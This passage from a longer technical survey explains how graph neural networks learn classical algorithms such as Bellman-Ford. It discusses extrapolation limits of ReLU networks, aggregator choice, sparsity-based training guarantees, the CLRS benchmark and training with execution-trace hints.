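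In the monster game, each fight adds the distance travelled times the gain in level to the player's total, and the player may only fight stronger monsters. The sequence of fights with the lowest total is a shortest path, but the network also has to learn the formula for each fight. Bellman-Ford needs seven steps here, yet four layers did almost as well as seven. Xu and colleagues explain this with a version of the algorithm that searches from both ends. In the earlier four-node graph, two steps forward from A give B a distance of 2 and C a distance of 5. Two steps back from D give B a distance of 4 and C a distance of 1. Adding the two distances at either B or C gives the correct total of 6, which ordinary Bellman-Ford takes three steps to find. Xu and colleagues did not check whether the trained network works this way. More data also helped the aligned network far more. Going from 40,000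 to 80,000 examples raised the four-layer GNN's accuracy by 23 points and that of Deep Sets by 0.2.

The last task is the subset sum problem, for which no fast general algorithm is known. The researchers designed Neural Exhaustive Search for this task. It runs the same modules on each of the 63 non-empty subsets of six numbers and takes the maximum of the results, so the modules only have to recognise a sum of zero. With twelve numbers, it would have to process 4,095 subsets. Dynamic programming builds a solution from the solutions of smaller subproblems, and a textbook version solves subset sum by listing every total that some subset can reach. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that GNNs fail on this task because dynamic programming cannot solve it. The GNN is still badly aligned with the textbook method, however, because the method's table has one entry per possible total,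 while the GNN keeps one vector per number.

In all four tasks, the test problems had as many objects as the training problems. The results support the claim about data, but they give no evidence about larger inputs.

### What ReLU networks do outside the training range

The same six researchers studied larger and unfamiliar inputs in a later paper on extrapolation, which starts from the finding that ReLU networks soon follow a straight line outside their training range. For example, the function 0.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) equals x² exactly at 0, 0.5 and 1. Past 0.5 both units stay on, so the function has a constant slope of 1.5, and at 10 it gives 14.5 instead of 100. Any ReLU network eventually becomes linear along a line from the origin, because far enough out each unit stays either on or off.

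That argument does not show how soon the line becomes straight. Xu and colleagues proved a rate for two-layer networks in an idealised setting, with infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Let v be any direction and t the distance along it. Then

$$\left|\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right|<\varepsilon \quad\text{once } t \text{ is of order } 1/\varepsilon$$

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. To see what happens in practice, they trained ordinary networks in over 2,000 combinations of task and settings, then fitted a straight line to each network's predictions along 5,000 random directions outside the training range. For the nonlinear functions they tried, more than 96% of these fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight.

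A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate only functions that are straight along each such line. These include linear functions and |x|, which has a different slope on each side of zero.

A network needs suitable training data to extrapolate even a linear function. Xu and colleagues proved, again for the idealised setting, that the network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they fixed one input at a constant value or allowed only positive values, the networks often extrapolated badly. Distances and edge lengths are never negative, so the inputs to a Bellman-Ford step do not meet the theorem's condition. The evidence that networks can extrapolate shortest paths therefore comes more from experiments than from this theorem.

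### Why the minimum extrapolates and the sum does not

With a minimum aggregator, the message function M only has to add a distance to an edge length. Addition is linear, so M can extrapolate to larger values, and the aggregator computes the nonlinear part, the minimum, exactly.

With a sum aggregator, M and the update function U must together compute the minimum, which they can learn to do within the training range. Suppose a node has two neighbours and M receives each candidate distance (the neighbour's distance plus the edge length) as a single number. If M learns to output that number and its square, candidates of 5 and 7 give sums of 12 and 74, while candidates of 6 and 6 give sums of 12 and 72. Because the second sums differ, U can learn to return 5 in the first case and 6 in the second.

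Multiplying all lengths by ten takes the candidates far outside the training range, where each output of M is a straight line, ax + b. The sum over two neighbours is then a(x₁ + x₂) + 2b. Candidates of 50 and 70 give the same sum as candidates of 60 and 60, 120a + 2b, so U must return the same answer for both pairs. The correct answers are 50 and 60, so U will be wrong by at least 5 on one pair, whatever its weights. A mean aggregator has the same weakness, because it is the sum divided by the number of neighbours. A minimum aggregator returns the correct answer for both pairs.

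Xu and colleagues turn this into a general hypothesis, linear algorithmic alignment. It states that if a network can still compute the target function when its modules are replaced by linear functions, then a suitable training set from a limited range is enough for it to learn the function outside that range too. Ordinary alignment requires only that each module's function be easy to learn, and some nonlinear functions are. Whether the nonlinear part is built in or learned matters much less for accuracy within the training range.

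The experiment testing this hypothesis used 10,000 training graphs of 20 to 40 nodes, with edge lengths from 1 to 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes, and in one version the edge lengths went up to 10. GNNs with a minimum aggregator extrapolated well, but GNNs with a sum aggregator did not. The two nodes whose shortest path the network had to find were never more than three edges apart in either training or testing, and every network had three layers. The experiment therefore shows that GNNs with a minimum aggregator can handle larger graphs and longer edges, but it doesn't test longer computations.

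The best aggregator depends on the algorithm. To find the largest number of neighbours of any node in a graph, a network should add up 1 for each neighbour and then take the maximum over all nodes. Xu and colleagues proved the hypothesis for a one-layer GNN built this way, in their idealised setting, and showed that a GNN that uses a sum for both operations does not extrapolate well. The proof requires variety in the training graphs. It describes each graph by a vector of four numbers: the largest and smallest numbers of neighbours, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. Across the training set, these vectors must span all four dimensions. A cycle of n nodes gives (2, 2, 2n, 2n), so a training set made up only of cycles fails the condition. The correct answer for every cycle is 2, so a network could fit this training set perfectly while ignoring its input. In the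 experiments, errors were higher after training on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node has four neighbours.

A designer can build in other nonlinear operations too. For multiplication, a network can take logarithms, add them and apply the exponential function, which leaves only a linear step to learn. The activation function can also help. Two-layer networks with the activation x² extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks with the same activation did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers.

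### GNNs as dynamic programmers

Both papers by this group describe GNNs as well suited to dynamic programming. In Bellman-Ford, each subproblem is to find the shortest route to a node using at most k edges, and that node holds the answer. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) found that earlier work had supported this claim with little more than the Bellman-Ford example, and set out to state it precisely.

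The difficulty is that neural networks multiply and add real numbers, while shortest-path algorithms add numbers and take minimums. Both pairs of operations form a semiring, a system with two operations that fit together as multiplication and addition do. In ordinary arithmetic, 3 × (2 + 5) equals 3 × 2 + 3 × 5. In the shortest-path system, addition plays the part of multiplication and the minimum plays the part of addition, so the same rule becomes 3 + min(2, 5) = min(3 + 2, 3 + 5). Dudzik and Veličković describe one computation in three stages that works with either pair. For node C at step 2 of the four-node example, it goes like this:

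1. Copy the inputs to the edges. The edge from A gets A's distance, 0, and the edge from B gets B's distance, 2. Each edge also has its own length, 7 and 3.
2. Combine the numbers on each edge into a message with the first operation. Here that is addition, and the messages are 7 and 5.
3. Collect the messages at the node with the second operation. The minimum of 7, 5 and C's old value of 7 is 5. (D is still at infinity, so its message changes nothing.)

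A GNN layer has the same three stages, with a learned function in stage 2 and the aggregator in stage 3. GNNs usually concatenate a message's inputs and apply a linear function to them, which corresponds to the addition in stage 2. An algorithm that arranges inputs, messages and outputs differently needs a different network.

The Floyd-Warshall algorithm finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes by trying each third node as a stop on the way. It stores a result for each pair, but its messages involve three nodes. Ordinary GNNs have messages only for pairs, so Dudzik and Veličković added messages for triples. They tested the change on the CLRS benchmark, a set of tasks based on classical textbook algorithms, with test inputs from outside the training distribution. On six tasks, the average score rose from 35.2% to 39.4%. Insertion sort improved from 15.4% to 24.7%, but Floyd-Warshall,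 which inspired the design, improved only from 7.5% to 9.0%. Over 27 tasks with a stronger network, the gain averaged 4.4 points on algorithms that work on pairs and 1.0 on the others. The theory led to a better design, but the better-aligned network still got most of Floyd-Warshall wrong. Messages for triples also take much more computation, since a graph of 100 nodes has 10,000 ordered pairs and a million triples.

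### Representing an algorithm is not the same as learning it

Alignment means that the right weights exist and that each module's function is easy to learn by itself, but training on final answers may not find those weights. A recent theorem about what networks can represent illustrates this gap by showing how little is required for the right weights to exist.

*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit computes a function to within ε, for inputs between −1 and 1, some neural network computes it to within 2ε. A circuit here is a finite, loop-free arrangement of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and maximums. The proof replaces each operation with a small network that approximates it and keeps the wiring, so the size of the circuit limits the size of the network. Circuits that divide need an extra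 condition to keep them away from division by zero. The theorem covers MLPs, transformers and most other feedforward designs with at least one function that is not piecewise linear. It does not cover ReLU networks, but they can compute a maximum exactly, as x + ReLU(y − x).

For shortest paths, older theory that uses only the smoothness of the distance function requires a network whose size grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-E/2}$, where ε is the error and E is the number of edges. A graph of ten nodes with an edge between every pair has 45 edges, so halving the error multiplies that size by about six million. When the network copies the Bellman-Ford algorithm, the number of weights grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of 1/ε.

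The theorem gives no method for finding these weights from data, and Kratsios and colleagues state that their bounds leave out training time and the precision of the weights. The shortest-path result gives a separate network for each number of nodes. The network for ten nodes has 45 inputs and the one for twenty has 190, so neither can run on the other's graphs. Kratsios and colleagues advise treating the ability to approximate functions as "a baseline rather than a differentiator" and comparing architectures on properties such as inductive bias and how well they train. For example, the general theorem does not cover GNNs, because sharing weights across nodes restricts what they can compute, yet GNNs learn shortest paths from far fewer examples than MLPs.

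Even a well-aligned GNN can learn the two-edge shortcut described earlier, which makes no training errors if every shortest path in the training data has at most two edges. For example, in a GNN with three separately weighted layers, each with a minimum aggregator and modules that need only linear functions, the third layer could add 1,000 to every message, so that each node always keeps its old value. Using the same weights in every layer would rule out this particular shortcut, because the first two layers have to compute correct messages.

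The linear alignment hypothesis allows for such failures because it is only a claim that some suitable training set exists. Wittig and colleagues make a similar criticism of the wider literature. Results about what GNNs can represent often apply only to graphs of a fixed size, and analyses based on alignment mainly give guarantees for test data that resemble the training data. A guarantee for larger graphs has to specify which training graphs to use and what training should minimise.

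## When training provably recovers the algorithm: shortest paths

Nerem and colleagues prove that if a GNN with a minimum aggregator reaches a low enough loss on a particular set of small graphs, it carries out a fixed number of Bellman-Ford steps almost correctly on graphs of any size. The argument is easiest to follow for a network with five weights.

### Five weights and eight graphs

This network performs one Bellman-Ford step. From each neighbour's current distance $x_u$ and the length $w_{uv}$ of the edge to it, a node v computes

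$$h_v=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(r\,\min_{u}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p\,x_u+q\,w_{uv}+b)+c\Big)$$

The weights are p, q, r, b and c. Each node also counts as its own neighbour, joined by an edge of length 0, so it can keep its old value. With b = c = 0, the formula is exactly one Bellman-Ford step if p = q = r = 1, and also if p = q = 2 and r = ½. In general, this requires rp = 1, rq = 1 and rb + c = 0, with r positive and b not negative.

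The training set has eight path graphs. Four have a single edge, with length 2, 4, 6 or 8. The source starts at 0 and the other node at β, the large number that stands in for infinity. After one step, the other node should hold the edge's length. The other four graphs have two edges, the first with length 10, 12, 14 or 16 and the second with length 0. They start one step into the algorithm, so the middle node already holds its distance and the far node should copy it.

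In a single-edge graph of length ℓ, the update at the far node selects between two candidates, ReLU(pβ + b) from the node's own old value and ReLU(qℓ + b) from the source. Suppose the network gets all four of these graphs right.

1. The candidate from the node's own value does not depend on ℓ. If it were the smaller one for two different lengths, the network would give both the same answer, and one would be wrong. It can therefore be the smaller one for at most one length.
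2. For the other three lengths, the network uses the source's candidate. For the same reason, the inner ReLU can output zero for at most one of them.
3. For at least two lengths, then, the output is rqℓ + rb + c. This is a straight line in ℓ that equals ℓ at two different points, so rq = 1 and rb + c = 0.

The two-edge graphs give rp = 1 by the same argument, because the length reaches the far node through $x_u$. Neither r nor b can be negative. If r were negative, p and q would also be negative, and the candidate containing β would always be the smaller one. If b were negative, the source would output c = −rb > 0 instead of 0.

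None of these conditions depends on the size of the graph, so a network that is exactly right on the eight paths performs the step correctly on a graph of a million nodes. If the network is only approximately right, with every output on the eight paths within ε/20 of the correct value, then on any graph a node whose correct value is x gets an output between (1 − ε)x − ε and (1 + ε)x + ε. With ε = 0.1, training errors below 0.005 guarantee an output between 44.9 and 55.1 when the correct value is 50.

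The guarantee covers one step. Applying the network repeatedly can compound the error. With ε = 0.01, the bound after 100 steps allows answers up to about 2.7 times the correct value.

### Counting the weights in a larger network

A network with thousands of weights can fit the training graphs in many ways, and most of them have nothing to do with Bellman-Ford. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss:

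$$\text{loss} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta \times \text{number of non-zero weights}$$

The penalty, known as L0 regularisation, favours sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. Each of the network's L layers contains two small m-layer MLPs, one for messages and one for updates. The network has to learn K steps of Bellman-Ford, where K is at most L.

The proof counts the weights that the network cannot do without. Two of the training graphs are enough for this.

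The first is a single edge of length 1. Its two nodes must end with different values, 0 and 1. If the update MLP in any layer gave the same output for every input, the two nodes would be identical from then on. An MLP's output is constant whenever all the weights in one of its layers are zero. Each of the m layers in each of the L update MLPs therefore needs at least one non-zero weight, or at least mL in total.

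The other graph looks like a ladder with two rows of K + 1 nodes. Each node connects to the next node in its own row by an edge of length 0 and to the next node in the other row by an edge of length 1. The source is at the start of one row, so the last node in that row has distance 0 and the last node in the other row has distance 1. Apart from their distance from the source, the two end nodes have identical surroundings. Information that tells them apart must travel K steps, and it advances only in layers whose messages depend on both the neighbour's value and the edge length, so K layers need working message MLPs. Each of these MLPs needs at least one non-zero weight in each of its m layers, plus one more in its first layer, which has to read two inputs. Together they need at least mK + K non-zero weights.

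The total is mL + mK + K, which comes to 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 for two layers, two steps and two-layer MLPs. A hand-written Bellman-Ford network has exactly this many non-zero weights, all set to 1, and makes no errors, so the lowest possible loss is η(mL + mK + K).

Let M be the number of training-set nodes included in the loss. The theorem requires η to be less than 1/(2M(mL + mK + K)), which keeps the total penalty for the necessary weights below 1/(2M). Leaving out a necessary weight causes an error of at least 1/M, which is more than the penalty it could save. Each unnecessary weight adds η to the loss, which is more than the tolerance ε. A network whose loss is within ε of the minimum must therefore have exactly mL + mK + K non-zero weights.

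With so few weights, each step reduces to a formula with two constants:

$$h_v^{(k)}=\mu_k\,\min_{u}\big(h_u^{(k-1)}+\nu_k\,w_{uv}\big)$$

The network may still rescale distances in intermediate steps. For example, it could double them in the first step, then double the edge lengths in the second step and halve the sums. The rest of the training set consists mostly of paths with K + 1 edges, where every edge has length 0 except the first and one other. Varying these two lengths forces the rescalings to cancel out by the last step.

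By the theorem, each K-step distance has a relative error of at most Mε on any graph, though the proof in the 2025 version gives a bound of 2Mε. Even 2Mε is always below 1/(mL + mK + K), which is 10% in the example.

A K-step distance is the length of the shortest route with at most K edges, so the guarantee covers graphs with any number of nodes, but only routes of up to K edges. The 2025 abstract claimed correct results on "arbitrary shortest-path problems", whereas Nerem and colleagues' 2026 Conference on Learning Theory abstract mentions only K-step distances.

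### Training with and without the penalty

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of non-zero weights, because changing a weight from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count the same. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 penalty). They trained a two-layer network with 64 hidden units on two Bellman-Ford steps, adding eight more paths to the training set to make training easier. The 200 test graphs were short cycles, graphs of up to 200 nodes with every possible edge, and random graphs with about half of the possible edges. After training, the average relative error on the test graphs was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

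The training error did not reveal such a difference. In a smaller experiment with one layer and one step, both versions reached a training error of 0.002, but the test error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it.

The researchers also tested the two-step network on sparse random graphs with about five neighbours per node, running it once for two steps and three times in a row for six steps.

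| Test | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, L1 penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| One pass, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Three passes, L1 penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |
| Three passes, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |

In a single pass, the number of nodes barely affected the error of either network. Even without the penalty, the error on 1,000 nodes was below 2%, so the minimum aggregator and the chosen training graphs probably account for much of the success on larger graphs. The penalty mattered more when the network ran repeatedly. After three passes on 1,000 nodes, the error was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it. Three passes covered only six steps, and the experiments do not show what happens after hundreds.

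How much the penalty helps also depends on the network. When the layers passed only one number per node between them, the one-pass error on 1,000 nodes was 0.018 with the penalty and 0.031 without it. Repeated passes do not always increase the error: for a two-layer network trained on a single step without the penalty, it fell from 0.056 after one pass to 0.007 after three.

These experiments leave a gap between the theorem and the training method, because the theorem is about the L0 penalty, while the L1 penalty used in training also shrinks the weights that the algorithm needs. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent gets close enough to the minimum. However, the minimum value of the L0 loss has a known formula, so a researcher can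 check after training whether a network is close enough for the guarantee to apply. Nerem and colleagues report that their networks trained with the L1 penalty were close enough.

### What the designer supplied

None of the eight paths in the five-weight example has two routes to the same node. The network learns from them how to combine a distance with an edge length, but its ability to choose the shorter of two routes comes entirely from the minimum aggregator. Training only has to set a few scales correctly.

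The training graphs also contain a lot of knowledge, because the designers had to know the right solution to choose graphs that rule out specific wrong ones. Many graphs start partway through the algorithm, and the targets are the distances after K steps, so the supervision resembles hints. Random graphs with only final distances as targets would not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

The input must also mark the source. Wittig and colleagues trained a standard GNN that could not distinguish the source from other nodes, and its test error on 64-node graphs was 0.97, compared with 0.0035 for one that could.

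The guarantee also requires nonnegative edge lengths and a β greater than their sum. On directed graphs, Bellman-Ford can handle negative lengths as long as no cycle has a negative total length. The proof doesn't cover that case because it relies on every ReLU input being nonnegative.

Sparsity is a more general preference than the others, and it works here because Bellman-Ford is the sparsest way to fit the training graphs. The correct algorithm may not be the sparsest fit in other tasks, and in the earlier edge-counting example a penalty on weights can favour the wrong solution.

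Because so much is supplied in advance, the result is of little use for obtaining a shortest-path solver, but it explains when a low loss on small graphs is good evidence about performance on large ones. The 2026 abstract similarly describes sparsity regularisation as "a tool for analyzing" the role of algorithmic alignment.

### Other algorithms and other guarantees

Wittig and colleagues replace the L0 penalty with one that gradient descent can minimise, a sum of absolute weights in which different layers count differently. Their training set for K steps is only K + 1 paths. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, where ε is less than ½, the error on a K-step distance x is at most ε(x + 1). This guarantee requires a network with exactly K layers and single-number messages, and both the strength of the penalty and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with K. An ordinary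 L1 penalty gave most of the benefit in tests on 1,024 nodes, with an error of 0.0056, compared with 0.0033 for their penalty and 0.037 for a penalty on squared weights, which also gave very uneven results between training runs.

Their more general theorem, mentioned earlier, needs a measure of distance between inputs such that neither the network's output nor the correct answer changes sharply between nearby inputs. Suppose that N training inputs are enough for every possible input, of any size, to lie within a distance r of one of them. If the average training error is at most ε, then the error on any input is at most

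$$(B_{\text{network}}+B_{\text{target}})\,r+N\varepsilon$$

where each B limits how fast the corresponding function can change. The penalty in this version keeps the network's B small.

A large graph can be close to a small one because a minimum ignores repetition. A node with eighty neighbours whose values cluster around ten numbers behaves much like a node with ten neighbours. A plain sum does not ignore repetition, so a network that counts neighbours by summing can give arbitrarily large totals, and no finite training set comes close to all of them. The theorem also assumes that input values stay within a bounded range, so it covers larger graphs but not arbitrarily long edges.

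This approach also covers several other algorithms, including PageRank, which scores web pages by the scores of the pages linked to them. Stopping PageRank after K steps leaves an error of at most $\xi^K$, where ξ is a constant below 1. With the common choice of ξ = 0.85, 29 steps bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size, so a network of fixed depth is enough. The approach also covers the knapsack problem, the task of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. This becomes a shortest-path problem on a graph with one node for each combination of items considered and weight used. For a fixed number of items, the guarantee holds for any weight limit. But for most of these algorithms, the theorem shows only that a suitable training set exists. Finding one may take a great deal of computation, and Wittig and colleagues construct one only for Bellman-Ford.

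Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2025), in *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks*, apply the idea to physics. A standard method for simulating heat divides an object into cells and, at each time step, adds to every cell's temperature the heat flowing in from its neighbours. Because flows add up, the right aggregator is a sum. They trained a GNN only on pairs of identical triangular cells and proved that a training loss of ε leads to an error of order ε on any mesh, although the constant grows as the time step shrinks. They then searched for a short formula that reproduced the trained network's outputs and recovered the standard update rule. When they trained networks on the heat equation itself instead of on correct temperatures, and let each cell use information from farther away, the networks learned rules that the designers had not supplied and that were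 more accurate than the standard one.

Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues address the other gap by proving that training succeeds. They train MLPs on an algorithm's individual instructions, encoded as binary patterns, and average many copies that started from different random weights. A GNN then uses the averaged MLP as its update function and rounds every output to 0 or 1, so small errors do not build up. They prove that, with high probability, the network runs the whole algorithm without error if the MLPs are infinitely wide. The result covers breadth-first search, depth-first search, Bellman-Ford and any other algorithm in which nodes exchange messages of limited size with their neighbours.

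It also has a size limit. Each node writes to its own slot so that messages don't mix when a node adds them up, and a graph with at most D neighbours per node needs D² + 1 slots. A network built for five neighbours has 26 slots and cannot handle a node with many more neighbours. Some of the algorithms also need a limit on the number of nodes. The designer supplies even more than in the work on sparsity, because the training examples already contain every instruction of the algorithm.

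## Learning an algorithm's steps from execution traces

Designing a training set that provably forces a network to compute correctly takes new mathematical work for almost every algorithm. It is easier to supervise the network with the algorithm's own steps. A researcher runs the algorithm on many small inputs, records the intermediate states for each input as an execution trace, and trains the network to reproduce the traces step by step. This is the usual method in neural algorithmic reasoning, where researchers already know the algorithm and the network has to learn to perform it.

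### One step of Bellman-Ford inside a network

The standard design is called encode-process-decode. An encoder turns the algorithm's current state into vectors, a processor performs one step on them, and a decoder turns the result back into a state. Veličković and colleagues used this design for their Bellman-Ford networks, which also learned breadth-first search, an algorithm that marks the nodes it has reached from the source.

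In the four-node graph, step 1 leaves A at 0, B at 2 and C at 7, with D still unreached. At the next step, node C goes through four stages:

1. The encoder takes C's distance (7), a mark showing that the search has reached C, and the hidden vector that the processor left at C one step earlier. It combines them into 32 numbers.
2. The processor, a GNN layer with a maximum aggregator, collects messages from A, B and D, which depend on the edge lengths 7, 3 and 1, and one from C itself. It then gives C a new hidden vector.
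3. The decoder predicts C's next state. The right answer is a distance of 5, with B as the predecessor.
4. A small termination network estimates from all the hidden vectors whether the algorithm has finished. If it hasn't, the predicted distances and marks become the next step's input.

In symbols, for node i at step t:

$$z_i^{(t)}=f\big(x_i^{(t)},h_i^{(t-1)}\big),\qquad H^{(t)}=P\big(Z^{(t)},E\big),\qquad y_i^{(t)}=g\big(z_i^{(t)},h_i^{(t)}\big)$$

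Here x is the current state, h the hidden vector, E the edge lengths and y the predicted next state. The encoder f and decoder g are single linear layers, so the processor P has to do most of the computation. All three use the same weights at every step.

Veličković and colleagues used the longest shortest-path length in the graph plus 1 in place of infinity. In this graph that is 7, which is also C's real distance after step 1, so only the reached mark separates C from the unreached D.

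### What the hints add to the loss

The recorded distances, marks and predecessors are the hints. Suppose the network predicts 5.5 for C's distance and gives B a probability of 0.8 of being the predecessor. The squared error of the distance is 0.25, and the usual penalty for the predecessor is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, average such errors over all T steps and K kinds of hint, then add the error of the final output:

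$$\text{loss}=\ell_{\text{out}}(\hat y,y)+\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_k\big(\hat h_k^{(t)},h_k^{(t)}\big)$$

Because of the averaging, the hints of a 100-step trace count no more against the final answer than those of a 3-step trace.

Veličković and colleagues measured how the hints affect accuracy on Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm. Prim's algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all nodes, by adding one node at a time. The table shows how often the networks, trained on 20-node graphs, ended with the right predecessor for a node.

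| Training targets | 20 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford, every step, with breadth-first search | 97% | 89% |
| Bellman-Ford, every step, alone | 78% | 81% |
| Bellman-Ford, final answer only | 96% | 79% |
| Prim, every step | 93% | 90% |
| Prim, final answer only | 71% | 24% |

Hints helped a great deal with Prim's algorithm, but with Bellman-Ford they helped only in combination with breadth-first search, which looks through each node's neighbours in much the same way. Good final answers also don't prove that the network follows the algorithm. On 100-node graphs, the Prim network picked the correct next node only 41% of the time, although it got 90% of the predecessors right.

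### Teacher forcing

No trace is available at test time, so each step starts from the network's own predictions. If the network predicts 2.4 for B after step 1, even a perfect second step gives C a distance of 5.4. Teacher forcing prevents this during training by supplying B's true distance, 2, whatever the network predicted. This makes training more stable, but the network is never trained on the slightly wrong inputs it will receive at test time.

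Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, compromised by supplying the true hints with probability 0.5 at each step. Without any teacher forcing, errors in numerical hints tended to grow without limit along the trace. Ibarz and colleagues stabilised training in other ways, for example by capping gradient size, and then dropped teacher forcing. Restoring it made results much worse on sorting and on Kruskal's algorithm, another method for minimum spanning trees, but better on simple string matching.

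Ibarz and colleagues also changed what the network passes from one step to the next. Earlier networks passed on a single choice, such as "B is C's predecessor", which blocks the gradient just as a built-in solver does. Their network passes on probabilities instead, such as 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A, so the gradient from an error at a later step can pass back through the earlier steps and correct the weights.

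### Thirty algorithms from one textbook

The 2022 benchmark's dataset, CLRS-30, is named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. It covers 30 algorithms, chosen from a list of 94 algorithms and data structures in the book. It excludes problems with no known fast exact algorithm, so that answers for large inputs are reliable. It also excludes tasks with numerical answers, where the score would depend on how a network represents numbers, and algorithms such as merge sort that need memory beyond the input's own elements. Shortest-path algorithms are included, but the answer is each node's predecessor, and the distances are only hints. Twelve of the algorithms are for graphs and four are for sorting. The others cover searching, dynamic programming, strings, geometry and a few smaller groups.

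CLRS-30 represents every task as a graph, even sorting. Insertion sort turns the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 into 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In the graph, each number is a node that stays in place and points to the number before it in the current order, so after the first step 5 points to 2. The hints are these pointers, plus markers for the number being inserted and its new place. The textbook procedure finds that place by moving back one position at a time, but a GNN node can compare itself with all the others at once, so the trace skips those moves. As far as possible, each hint is designed to be predictable from the previous ones in a single round of messages.

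All four sorting algorithms give the same output for the same list, and only their hints distinguish them.

The original training set has 1,000 traces per algorithm on inputs of 16 elements, and the test inputs have 64. Ibarz and colleagues instead generated new examples throughout training, with inputs of varying sizes up to 16 elements. The score, micro-F1, is roughly the share of individual predictions that are right. In the original set-up, the true trace sets how many steps the network runs, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the network can decide when to stop.

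The best of the first five designs averaged about 52% on the larger inputs, and later networks score far higher. One of the five, a GNN with a maximum aggregator, scored 99% on Bellman-Ford at 16 nodes and 92% at 64, but on bubble sort its score fell from 95% to 5%.

### From clean data to raw inputs

In 2021, Veličković and Blundell proposed training on execution traces as preparation for problems without clean inputs. To avoid the scalar bottleneck, they suggested keeping the trained processor fixed and training a new encoder and decoder around it on raw data, such as live traffic measurements.

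Numeroso and Bacciu (2023), in *Dual Algorithmic Reasoning*, applied the idea to blood vessels in the brain. They trained a processor on two related problems. Maximum flow is the problem of finding how much can pass between two nodes through edges of limited capacity, and minimum cut is the problem of finding the edges with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates those nodes. The two problems always have the same optimal value. They then used the trained processor to help classify vessels, whose type probably depends on how blood flows through them. This clearly improved classification, and learning both problems together was essential to the improvement. According to the essay in The Gradient, the vessel graph, from a mouse brain, was 180,000 times larger than the training graphs. Better classification doesn't show that the processor still computes correct flows at that size.

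The same essay describes a system that configures computer networks to meet a list of requirements once the routing protocol has run. Exact solvers can be extremely slow at this task. The researchers generated random configurations, ran the protocol on them and recorded which requirements each one met, then trained a GNN to go from requirements back to configurations. In some cases the system was more than 490 times faster than the best earlier method. It met over 90% of the requirements on average, which is enough for a first draft that an engineer checks but not for automatic use.

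### Training without hints

Researchers have to design hints by hand for each algorithm, and the best design can depend on the network. Training on hints can also fail to teach the intended algorithm. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) examined a network trained on the hints of insertion sort. The order in its predicted hints often disagreed with its final output, as if it had learned two separate tasks. A network trained without hints settled almost all of its output in the first few steps, so it had found a parallel method instead of inserting one number at a time.

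They then made three changes to improve training without hints. The network still decodes its state and encodes it again at every step, but it isn't trained to match a given state. It no longer receives the elements' positions when the answer doesn't depend on them. The loss also has an extra term, which uses pairs of inputs that require the same steps. For example, any comparison-based sorting method takes the same steps on the lists 5, 2, 4 and 90, 10, 30, because their elements are in the same relative order. The term pushes the network to give matching elements in the two inputs similar vectors at every step, without specifying the steps.

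With the first two changes, the network beat the standard hint-trained one on 14 of 18 tasks. Four of those are sorting algorithms, which become a single task without hints, so 11 of 15 is a fairer count. The extra term raised the sorting score from 91% to 98.7% but barely changed the results on minimum spanning trees. The standard hint-trained networks scored between 32% and 80% on sorting. Hint-ReLIC, a more elaborate way of using hints, still did better on most graph algorithms, and on Floyd-Warshall it scored 72% against 42%. Hints were therefore less necessary than the field had assumed, but using them well still helped on harder graph tasks.

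### Supervising the encoder

When a hint-trained network does badly, the loss doesn't reveal whether the processor computes badly or the encoder has already lost information that the processor needs. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, gave the encoder a task of its own. A second set of decoders tries to recover the current state directly from the encoder's output, before the processor has touched it:

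$$\text{loss}=\sum_t\Big(L^{(t)}_{\text{next state}}+\lambda\,L^{(t)}_{\text{current state}}\Big)$$

They also replaced the usual linear encoder with one that contains a GNN layer. The average score on all thirty CLRS tasks rose from 83.63% to 87.11%, and the score on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up, rose from about 60% to nearly 100%.

A second version hides some hint values and trains the encoder to fill them in. In depth-first search, each node has a colour, a discovery time and a finishing time. A node with a discovery time but no finishing time must be grey, so the encoder can work out a hidden colour from the two times. This version averaged 88.41%.

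The evidence for the last improvement is weaker than for the first. The 88.41% uses the best result from five settings of how much to hide, and about 60% of the gain over 87.11% comes from the two string-matching algorithms, whose scores varied by around 19 points between runs. With the old linear encoder, recovering the state gave only marginal gains on some tasks, so it is not enough alone, and the larger encoder probably explains much of the improvement. Training took 0.79 GPU hours for the first version and 1.30 for the second, compared with 0.52 for the standard network.

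### Filling in a table for the knapsack problem

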